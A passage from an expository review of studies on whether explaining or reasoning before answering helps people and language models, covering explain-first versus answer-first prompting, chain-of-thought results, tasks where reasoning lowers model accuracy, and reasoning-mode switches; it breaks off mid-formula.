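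The last of Hirt and Markman's three studies indicated that thinking about an alternative does little to reduce certainty unless the alternative seems plausible. The method is therefore least dependable when people need it most, because someone who is already certain of an outcome may find every alternative far-fetched.

Considering alternatives can move a forecast away from the explained outcome without making it more accurate. If an experimenter happens to ask about a very likely outcome, such as the favourite winning a one-sided match, a person who imagines several ways for the favourite to lose could end up with a worse forecast. An experiment can therefore show that considering alternatives removes the effect of being arbitrarily assigned one outcome to explain, without showing that the resulting forecast is good.

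### Thinking aloud and explaining

The control group in the vehicle experiment talked without explaining, which is an important difference. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies comparing people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had an effect on accuracy indistinguishable from zero, but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better than the silent groups.

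A newer experiment, *Scaling Up the Think-Aloud Method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), broadly supports the result for thinking aloud. Participants played the Game of 24, in which they combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Those asked to think aloud solved 49 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent for those who were not (p = 0.067). They also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7, a statistically significant difference. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that thinking aloud slowed people down without changing how they reasoned.

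The evidence is limited because, although 640 people thought aloud, only about 96 of them could be compared directly with the control group. That group had 60 people and played only three of the 20 sets of problems. The researchers also discarded attempts in which people said nothing relevant, which they could not do for the control group. Each problem had a three-minute limit, so a small loss of speed could explain some or all of the four-point gap.

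The benefit of explaining need not contradict the jam and poster studies, because the meta-analysis concerned tasks with an objective measure of performance. In many such tasks, an explanation can expose a mistake. Someone who has to say why she multiplied two numbers may notice that she should have added them. A student who praises a jam for its texture finds no mistake this way, because nothing in the sentence is wrong. The vehicle experiment shows that explaining doesn't always help even when there is an objective answer, since it can also lead people to a rule that fails.

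It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the explanation itself. Fox and colleagues found that people who report their thoughts generally take longer to finish, whether they explain or only think aloud. Thinking aloud does not improve accuracy, so the benefit probably does not come from just talking for longer. But people who have to explain may also be more likely to reread the problem or try a second method, and a silent group told to do the same might improve as much.

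## Prompts that put the explanation before or after the answer

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird compared people who explained before judging with people who explained afterwards. Ye and Durrett compared the same two orders in four language models on three tasks, and neither order was always better. Later work suggests that explaining first helps mainly when a task has steps to work through.

### Three tasks in two orders

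Ye and Durrett's prompts contained solved examples before each new question (few-shot prompting), and they changed the order by rewriting these examples. In one of them, a person in black is trying to knock down the last pin in a game of bowling, and the question is whether "The person is a girl" is true, false or neither. The solution had three versions:

- No explanation: Neither
- Answer-first: Neither, because not every person is a girl.
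- Explain-first: Because not every person is a girl, this answer is Neither.

This example comes from E-SNLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The second task is the set of synthetic puzzles about who knows whom. To answer who hangs out with a student, for instance, the model has to link "Mary hangs out with Danielle" to "Danielle is a student". The third task, Adversarial HotpotQA, requires combining facts from two paragraphs and ignoring two misleading ones. Ye and Durrett chose its questions so that half were ones a model had answered incorrectly in an earlier run, which partly explains why several scores are close to 50 percent.

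They tested OPT, a model from Meta, and three OpenAI models: GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. These are the percentages of correct answers for the last two, averaged over several sets of examples:

| Model and task | No explanations | Answer-first | Explain-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, puzzles | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| InstructGPT, E-SNLI | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
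| text-davinci-002, puzzles | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| text-davinci-002, HotpotQA | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| text-davinci-002, E-SNLI | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

Explaining before answering lowered InstructGPT's accuracy on E-SNLI by 15 points, to not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing. The standard deviation across example sets was only 2 to 2.5 points, so an unlucky choice of examples can't explain the drop. Text-davinci-002 gained 6.5 points on the same task, but this result is much less certain because its explain-first scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across just three example sets.

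OPT and GPT-3 also did worse on E-SNLI and the puzzles when they explained first. OPT's score on the puzzles fell from 40.5 to 29.6 percent. Both models did better on HotpotQA when they explained first.

Ye and Durrett do not explain why E-SNLI was so different for InstructGPT. This may be because E-SNLI explanations contain no intermediate steps. "Not every person is a girl" is a reasonable defence of "neither" once someone has chosen that label, but writing it does little to help a model choose, because a model could write a similar sentence about almost any pair, including pairs for which "neither" is wrong. In a HotpotQA example, by contrast, the explanation names a journalist and then gives his birth year, which is the answer to the question.

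### What the examples contribute

When the model answers first, the explanations in the solved examples can affect its score, and the difference between the first two columns of the table estimates this effect. The difference between the last two columns estimates the effect of the model writing its own explanation before answering, although the wording of the examples also changes slightly.

For text-davinci-002 on the puzzles, including explanations in the examples added 9.1 points, and having the model explain before answering added another 5.8. Someone who compared only the explain-first score with the baseline would credit the model's own reasoning with the whole 14.9-point gain. For InstructGPT on E-SNLI, explanations in the examples added 2.6 points and explaining first took away 17.6, so the same comparison would understate the harm from explaining first.

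Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a similar control. Their paper made chain-of-thought prompting popular, and its main result was that a few examples with written reasoning greatly improved how well large models solved maths problems. PaLM, a Google model, went from 17.9 to 56.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Such examples might have helped only by bringing relevant knowledge to bear, in which case the reasoning should also help when it comes after the answer. To test this, Wei and colleagues moved it there. These are the results for LaMDA, another Google model:

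| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 6.5% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Easier maths problems (MAWPS) | 43.2% | 43.6% | 57.9% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 59.5% | 63.0% | 85.8% |
| Is a coin still heads up after some flips? | 49.0% | 50.2% | 99.6% |
| Join the last letters of two words | 5.8% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

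Reasoning placed after the answer barely helped, so the gain on these tasks came from writing the steps before the answer. In the coin task, a model that has written that the coin was flipped once only has to work out what one flip does. If it answers immediately, it has to count the flips and apply the result without writing anything, and LaMDA did no better than guessing at this.

Wei and colleagues also had the model precede its answer with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. It got 6.4 percent of the GSM8K problems right, so extra text without content did not help either.

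On the puzzles, unlike the sums, text-davinci-002 did gain from explanations that came after the answers. Perhaps those explanations showed which two sentences to link, whereas seeing how one sum was worked out does not give the result of another. The model was also different, and InstructGPT gained nothing from the same kind of examples.

Reasoning before answering did not help every model or task in this study. It lowered the accuracy of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. It also lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score on a test of everyday common sense from 79.5 to 73.5 percent.

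### Agreement between explanation and answer

When InstructGPT answered the puzzles before explaining, its explanations nearly always agreed with its answers, but only about half were true to the text. When it explained first, fewer of its explanations agreed with its answers (64.8 percent), but more were true to the text (72.8 percent). The other three models showed the same pattern on the puzzles.

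One answer-first reply shows how this happens. Asked who calls a governor, the model answered "Tiffany" and explained that Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas. Tiffany does call Nicholas, but the text describes him as a musician. Because the model had already written "Tiffany", its explanation could support that answer only by describing someone she calls as a governor. The correct answer was Matthew, who calls a different man.

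When a model explains first, its answer can also contradict a correct explanation. On HotpotQA, InstructGPT correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then answered that Atzerodt was older.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. On the puzzles, the explanations that agreed with the answer most often were the answer-first ones, which cannot have produced it. A user who trusted explanations because they supported the answer would put the most trust in those that had no influence on it. (The pattern is not universal, since InstructGPT's explain-first explanations agreed with its answers more often on HotpotQA, by 91.2 to 82.0 percent.)

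An explanation written before the answer can affect that answer, but does not necessarily do so. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model's answer can be fixed before the model writes its reasoning, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that this was common on the tasks it tested.

It is more useful to know whether an explanation is factual. When InstructGPT answered the puzzles before explaining, the truth of its explanation matched the correctness of its answer 89.6 percent of the time. Ye and Durrett therefore went through the model's five most likely answers in order and took the first one with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4 to 74.8 percent. The explanations came after the answers, so they affected the final choice only because a separate program checked them against the text.

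### Asking for a justification afterwards

In the experiments described so far, whenever the researchers wanted the model to give an explanation, they included explanations in the examples. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) tested whether merely asking for a justification changes the answer. Both prompts used the same three solved examples and told the model to state its final answer immediately, but one also told it to justify the answer afterwards. The researchers turned off any reasoning the model would otherwise write before its reply.

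One study tested 13 small and mid-sized models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on nine benchmarks. Asking for a justification improved accuracy in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The answer came before the justification in almost every reply, so the improvement cannot have come from the model reading its own justification. The average relative gain was 15.6 percent, but hard tests on which the models got almost nothing right inflate this figure. For example, one model's score on a maths competition doubled from 1.44 to 2.88 percent. Across all 117 combinations, the average gain was about two percentage points.

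However, the request for a justification still comes before the answer. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model partly prepares for what it will write next, and that preparing to justify an answer helps it find the right one. To check that the justification itself matters, they asked three of the models for something other than a justification. The first column below gives the average for the same three models when they answered directly.

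| Benchmark | Answer only | Then summarise | Then state confidence | Then justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 33.7% | 32.6% | 34.5% | 35.9% |
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 41.6% | 43.5% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.8% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.8% |

Asking for a justification gave the best score each time, but it was only 0.7 to 1.4 points better than asking how confident the model was, and the confidence prompt also asked for a brief explanation. On MMLU-Pro, even asking for a summary helped, so some of the gain there probably has little to do with justification.

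Wei and colleagues found no such benefit on most of their tasks, but a two-point effect would have been hard to see in their results, and they used a much older model. In both studies, reasoning after the answer did far less for maths than working beforehand. When Sin and colleagues turned the working text back on at a low setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored as follows on the AMC 8, a maths competition for school students:

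| | Answer only | Answer, then justify |
|---|---|---|
| No working text | 35.1% | 37.3% |
| Working text before the reply | 82.8% | 89.2% |

Working through the problem before replying added almost 48 points, and asking for a justification added two. The request appears to add more when working text is on, but this may be because it changes how much the model writes before replying. Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, left its working text empty on 78 percent of the AMC 8 problems when told only to answer immediately, and scored 23.5 percent. When told to justify its answer as well, it scored 91.8 percent. Anyone comparing only the visible replies would wrongly credit the justification with most of that gain.

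### Which tasks benefit from explaining first

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, it raised the average only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent.

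They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same division, with little or no gain on questions about common sense, ordinary language or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, as much as 95 percent of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and results were better still when the model wrote the plan and a conventional program executed it. This fits the coin and letter tasks, where the method is obvious and the hard part is keeping track.

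Reasoning first can also help on questions that mostly involve little calculation, such as those in the style of a medical licensing exam. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that it raised GPT-4's score on such questions from 78.6 to 82.6 percent. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, it made almost no difference for GPT-4 (67.3 against 67.1 percent), and Meta's Llama 3 did slightly worse when it reasoned first.

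These averages can also hide how many individual answers changed. A rise from 56.1 to 56.8 percent is a net gain of seven correct answers in 1,000, but the model might have corrected 107 answers and spoiled 100 others. Accuracy figures do not apply to preferences, such as which of two homes to choose. A gain in maths does not imply a gain in grading either, since the essay-scoring studies Sprague and colleagues cite found no improvement.

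### Explanations from other sources

Ye and Durrett's examples contained explanations that people had written or that followed a template. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared explanations from several sources. They gave four models six solved examples at a time, choosing questions that the model had previously got wrong. The explanations came from the model itself, from one of two other models, or from people where a dataset included human explanations. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

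| Task | No explanations | Model's own | From GPT-4o-mini | From o3-mini | From people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 | – |
| True/false expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 | – |
| Causal judgment | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 | – |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 | – |

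Explanations helped most with true/false expressions, which have to be worked out step by step. They also helped a lot with sarcasm, a result that fits less well with the division between symbolic and other tasks. Explanations again did not help on E-SNLI, where those from o3-mini lowered accuracy by almost 12 points and human ones made almost no difference.

These results do not show that either order is better. The instructions for examples with the model's own explanations asked for the answer first, but the examples showed the explanation first. In the maths baseline, some of the models probably wrote out their working without being shown any. Two of the four models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which got only 11 and 34 percent of GSM8K problems right in Sin and colleagues' direct-answer test. If they had done no better in this baseline, the average could not have exceeded about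 61 percent, even with perfect scores from the other two.

Dhaini and colleagues also shuffled the explanations, so that each example had an explanation of a different question from the same dataset. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points with GPT-4o-mini's explanations and 3.8 points with the models' own. The content of the explanations therefore matters, but it may not account for the whole benefit. On the true/false expressions, shuffling GPT-4o-mini's explanations lowered accuracy from 92.6 to about 74.5 percent, still above the 67.1 percent without explanations. This comparison is rough because the two conditions used different examples. Even a mismatched explanation shows the model that it should write one, though, and on a task like this, writing out the steps may be most of what a correct answer requires.

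## Human tasks where thinking hurts, given to language models

Sprague and colleagues found that working through steps helps models mainly with maths and symbolic tasks, but their survey gives little idea of where it does real harm. To find such cases, Liu and colleagues chose six tasks from psychology on which researchers had reported that thinking makes people worse, and gave versions of them to models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Nearly all the models did worse on three of the tasks when they reasoned before answering: learning an artificial grammar, matching faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. Results were mixed on the other three, which involved contradictions, tilted cups and a choice between apartments.

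For the direct answers, Liu and colleagues told the models to give only the answer and cut them off after ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. In the other condition, they told the models to reason before answering.

### Letter strings from an artificial grammar

An artificial grammar is a set of rules for building strings of letters. People who study strings that follow the rules can often tell which new strings also follow them, even though they can't explain how they know. In one experiment, people who had to put what they had learned into words did worse at this afterwards, but some similar studies have found no harm.

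Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, they showed a model 15 valid strings and then asked, one at a time, whether each of 44 new strings was valid. Half of the new strings broke the rules because of a single changed letter, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
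| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Three other Llama models, which scored not far above guessing when they answered directly, fell by about two points each. GPT-4o's 23-point fall is therefore not typical. It was the only model that did well without reasoning, so its score had the most room to fall. GPT-4o also did worse after reasoning on two simpler kinds of grammar, and made no mistakes on the simplest kind with or without reasoning.

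In one of its reasoning failures, GPT-4o rejected the valid string DGBDQC because it had six letters, writing that all 15 example strings had seven. Only six of the examples had seven letters, and five had six. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC also occurs somewhere in the examples, so a judgment based on familiar pairs would have favoured accepting it. Telling GPT-4o to look for such pairs while reasoning raised its accuracy only to 68.4 percent.

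The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is a difference between two models. On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o got 94.0 percent right when it answered directly, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, got 57.7 percent. Nobody could switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so its direct accuracy is unknown, and differences in training could explain part of the gap. However, GPT-4o scored only 62.5 percent after reasoning on what appear to be the same 440 problems, so most of the drop also occurs within a single model.

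GPT-4o's drop was also larger on this subset (31.5 points) than on all 4,400 problems (23.1 points). The subset's 440 problems seem to have come from only ten of the 100 grammars, so a few unusual grammars could greatly affect its result.

### Matching a face that stays in view

For the face task, Liu and colleagues used computer-generated photographs. A model saw one face and had to find the same person among five others. All five shared the same seven listed features, including age group, eye colour and hair type. There were 500 problems, and random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

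| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

All six models did worse after reasoning, although the drop for InternVL2 Llama3 76B was not significant. The two InternVL2 models often answered that every picture showed the same person, so their scores are a poor measure of face matching, with or without reasoning.

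The result looks like verbal overshadowing, but the explanations based on memory don't apply to the model, because it still has the original photograph in its prompt when it answers, while a witness has to remember the robber.

It is also unclear whether the models failed because words cannot capture a face. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 easier problems in which the five faces had different descriptions. Describing hair colour or age should be much more useful on these problems, so reasoning should have done less harm. Instead, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61 to 32 percent, a larger drop than on the original problems. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the effect generalises, but it also suggests that something other than the limits of language was responsible.

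Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, suggests another possibility, that models stop using a picture once they have written about it. Zhang tested newer models on spatial relations, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front, but not on faces. Six of eight open models were significantly less accurate when they reasoned before answering. Neutral filler text of the same length had little effect when Zhang closed the model's turn after it, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than one point of accuracy.

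Zhang then swapped pictures to measure how much a model's answer depended on what it could see. Let v be a picture and v′ its twin, with the same shapes but the other one in front. The effect of the picture is

E = P(answer that is right for v | v) − P(answer that is right for v | v′)

A model that always follows the picture has an E of 100 points, and a model that ignores the picture has an E of 0. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Alibaba model, had an E of 62.3 when it answered directly. When Zhang swapped the pictures but kept the reasoning the model had written about one of them, with the conclusion removed, E fell to 8.4. In a similar test using ordinary photographs, mirrored so that left became right, the average E across seven models fell from 69.6 to 3.4.

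A model can reasonably rely on its own description if the description is correct, but often it was not. In tests with overlapping shapes, there were 3,014 cases where one of these seven models was right when it answered directly and wrong after reasoning. In 57 percent of these cases, the last relation the model described was false. In another 24 percent, that relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

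Zhang also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models. The classifier could still identify which shape was in front with 88 to 93 percent accuracy at the point where the model described the relation. The visual information was still present, much as people's visual memory of a face seems to survive describing it.

Current leading models may not have this problem. Zhang found that reasoning did not harm any of six closed models. Three of them, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, followed the picture when it contradicted what they had written. The other three, which Zhang ran with their built-in reasoning off, followed their own text instead, as the open models did.

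### Two vehicles that break the rule

The third task was based on the Dax and Kez experiment, in which people who explained the categories had trouble learning the exceptions. Liu and colleagues replaced the unique colours with licence plates. In this list from their study, cold-climate vehicles belong to class A and warm-climate vehicles to class B, with two exceptions:

| Licence plate | Climate feature | Correct class | Class by the climate rule |
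|---|---|---|---|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | A | A |
| B34EFG | Made in Norway | A | A |
| C45HIJ | Used in mountain climbing | A | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | A | B (wrong) |
| E67NOP | Has treads | A | A |
| F78QRS | Heavily insulated | B | A (wrong) |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | B | B |
| H90WXY | Has wheels | B | B |
| J12ZAB | Lightly insulated | B | B |
| K23CDE | Used on safaris | B | B |

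A model that follows the climate rule gets eight of the ten vehicles right in every round, but one that looks up licence plates can get all ten right in the second round, because the conversation then contains every plate with its correct class.

GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to classify every vehicle correctly when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first, and with reasoning it often had not succeeded by the 15-round limit. Reasoning also raised the average from 2.3 to 6.4 rounds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. After reasoning, GPT-4o levelled off at an average of eight correct vehicles, as one would expect if it used the climate rule, though the average doesn't show whether it missed the same two vehicles each time.

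In the first round, before it had seen any of the plates, GPT-4o did better if it reasoned first. This fits Williams and Lombrozo's finding that explaining helps people find broad patterns, which are useful for new cases.

A further test fits the human explanation less well. Liu and colleagues replaced the unique plates with a plate type, which was 0 for every class A vehicle and 1 for every class B vehicle. Someone with a general preference for broad patterns should have found this simple rule, which had no exceptions. GPT-4o needed an average of 1.84 rounds when it answered directly, but after reasoning it failed to classify all ten vehicles correctly within seven rounds in 29 of 30 attempts. Reasoning may lead it to use patterns that make sense, such as insulation for cold climates, over patterns that are merely reliable.

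GPT-4o could use the plates when told to. With instructions to focus on the plate and first check whether it had seen the same one before, it got every vehicle right in the second round in all 15 attempts, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

The models also reasoned before predicting whether a vehicle was a Dax or a Kez, whereas people in the human experiment explained the classification after learning the correct answer. Liu and colleagues consider the two roughly equivalent, because a model's reasoning about the next vehicle can cover the earlier feedback. But people always explained a correct classification, and a model can argue plausibly for a wrong one. The models' earlier replies also seem to have stayed in the conversation. By the later rounds, the models that reasoned first would have had to find the plates among pages of their own arguments, while those that answered directly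 had only a short list to search. An experiment that asked for the reasoning after the feedback, and then deleted it, could separate these effects.

### Contradictions, tilted cups and apartments

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people are worse at noticing a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. Liu and colleagues expanded their 12 pairs of events to 1,608 and asked models whether two statements could both be true. These are the results for the largest of their three sets, on which guessing would give 50 percent:

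| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% | 68.2% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the models having seen many logic puzzles in training, which they can draw on when they reason, whereas the people in the original study had no expertise in logic. But Gemini and Claude 3 Opus must also have seen such puzzles, and they did worse when they reasoned. GPT-4o and Llama were close to guessing when they answered directly, so reasoning could hardly have lowered their scores.

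The task had also changed in ways that make the human effect less likely. People had to reconcile the second statement with the first. Half of the models' reasoning prompts asked only for ordinary reasoning, and the other half asked only why the second statement could be true. All of the prompts asked about the statements "as explicitly stated", which discourages a model from allowing for unstated exceptions the way people seem to.

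In the cup task, people saw drawings of two glasses, one containing water and one empty. They had to work out how full the empty glass should be for both to start pouring at the same angle. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. Liu and colleagues gave models 100 such drawings, each with four marked water levels as answer choices. The models scored between 35 and 42 percent when they answered directly and between 31 and 40 percent after reasoning. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few problems, a difference would have to be roughly 14 points to be significant.

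Liu and colleagues suggest that the models have no experience of movement to draw on, so there was no intuition for reasoning to disrupt. That is plausible, but the task can also be solved in words. For a rectangular glass of width w and height H, filled to height h, the water reaches the rim at an angle θ, where

tan θ = 2(H − h) / w if the glass is at least half full

tan θ = H² / (2wh) if it is at most half full

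A glass 2 units wide and 4 tall, filled to a height of 2, starts to pour when the tangent of its tilt angle is 2. A glass of the same height but twice the width starts to pour at the same angle when filled to a height of 1. A model that could read the dimensions from the drawing could therefore calculate the answer. Reasoning may not have helped because the models misread the drawings or did not know the geometry.

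The sixth task came from a 2004 experiment by Dijksterhuis. People saw 48 statements, one at a time for four seconds each. Every statement described a good, bad or neutral feature of one of four apartments. People who then did a distracting task before choosing the best apartment chose better than those who thought about the choice first.

This finding is disputed because many later researchers could not reproduce Dijksterhuis's similar result with cars. Both results concern deliberation, not giving reasons.

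Liu and colleagues wrote statements about 80 features and gave each model the full descriptions of four apartments at once. GPT-4o had rated how much each statement would matter to an average tenant, and the apartment with the highest total counted as the best. These are the average results over 300 choices:

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 76% |
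| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 10% |

Llama's score fell sharply because it often gave no answer after reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute the other results to memory, since people had to rely on an overall impression while the models could consult every statement. The models also had less to judge because the prompt, by its own description, included how much the tenant liked or disliked each feature. A model could therefore add up the scores, and written steps usually help with arithmetic. If deliberation never harmed people's choices, there is no difference between people and models to explain here.

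### Testing the human results as a guide

Liu and colleagues try to predict where reasoning will harm a model by finding tasks where thinking harms people, then asking whether the cause would also apply to a model. They tested six such tasks, and reasoning clearly harmed models on three. The second step could account for the other three, which they attribute to differences between people and models in knowledge, motor experience and memory. But they published these explanations together with the results, and almost any outcome could be explained by some similarity or difference between people and models. Writing down predictions for new tasks before running them would be a firmer test.

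They did test whether their tasks exposed failures unusually often. They had 50 comparisons between answering directly and reasoning first, each covering one model on one version of a task. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 comparisons in the study by Sprague and colleagues. None of the samples had as large an average drop in accuracy, and only 11 had as many comparisons in which reasoning lowered accuracy.

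In the published tables, reasoning lowered accuracy in 30 of the 50 comparisons. It lowered accuracy in 17 of the 18 comparisons on the tasks with grammars, faces and exceptions, but in only 13 of the 32 on the other three tasks.

The test shows that this set of results is very different from a typical mixture of benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence that the psychology was responsible. The 378 comparisons include maths and symbolic tasks, where reasoning helps a lot, so a set of tasks chosen simply to avoid maths would also look unusually bad. Random sampling also treats the 50 comparisons as independent, although they come from only six tasks, and when one model fails at a grammar task, similar models often fail at it too. The 50 also include the comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview, and three large drops that reflect Llama's missing answers about apartments.

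A better control would match each task with a similar one on which thinking does not hurt people's performance. For instance, people get worse at recognizing a face after describing it, but not at recognizing a spoken statement after putting it into words. If reasoning also hurt models on the first kind of task but not the second, the human results would be a useful guide to when reasoning hurts models.

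### Thinking switched on and off in newer models

Many newer models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, so researchers can test the same model with and without reasoning instead of comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues released the materials for all six tasks, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with current models. Researchers have compared the two modes on other tasks, with mixed results.

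Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested models on small operations with letters, such as deciding whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. These were the scores of Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

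Thinking helped when there were no examples and hurt when there were one or four. With four examples, the model missed 91 of the 400 real palindromes with thinking on, compared with 37 with it off. It almost never accepted a non-palindrome in either mode. Thinking had made the model less likely to call anything a palindrome, a little like the witnesses who became more reluctant to pick anyone after describing the robber.

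Checking a palindrome has clear steps, so the usual division between symbolic and other tasks would not predict this harm. The psychology would not predict it either, because there is no known human counterpart. In Gemma4-31B, a Google model, the switch made almost no difference on four tasks the model already did well. Larni and colleagues warn that the switch can also change the format of the conversation and the length of the reply, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning text.

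Results are also mixed when models have to work out what other people believe or want. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested two Qwen3 models on three sets of such questions:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
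| ToMBench (many mental states) | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

They also found that the score of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 83.8 to 69.3 percent on HiToM as they raised its reasoning effort from lowest to highest. They conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex social questions.

Some of the harm may come from cutting replies off before they reach an answer. Such replies count as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Gong and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made most of its HiToM errors in replies of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would cut off English text. When the researchers stopped the smaller Qwen3 model after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, it scored 70.6 percent on HiToM, well above its score in either mode.

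*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is a set of 100 trick questions that people find easy, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. Thinking raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each, but lowered GPT-5.4's score on questions about everyday physics by 26.7 points. Each category has only five questions, so a change on one or two of them could produce a drop of that size.

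Thinking sometimes neither fixes nor worsens a weakness. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B gave sources with bogus numbers about as much weight as sources with plausible ones, with thinking on or off.

Reasoning that makes a model less accurate on one task could improve its answers on another. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the grammar result to tests of stereotypes, which may depend on the same sort of learned statistical pattern. If reasoning makes a model follow such patterns less closely, the model will do worse at an artificial grammar but may also repeat fewer stereotypes. The study found that reasoning affected social and non-social associations differently, so the comparison with grammars explains only part of the result.

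Language models may still reason in their replies when thinking is switched off. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to give only the final answer. On school maths problems, 43 percent of replies still ran longer than 16 tokens, and most of these contained reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening of each answer themselves and limiting the model to 16 more tokens.

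The choice of baseline can change the result a great deal. Qwen4-Max, an Alibaba flagship model, gained only 2.7 points from reasoning on competition maths when the researchers compared it with requested answers, but 16.0 points when they compared it with forced answers. With its reasoning mode off, it had still given long replies to 79 percent of the requests for an answer alone. Ariel and colleagues estimate the gain over requested answers as

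(1 − w) × (C − F)

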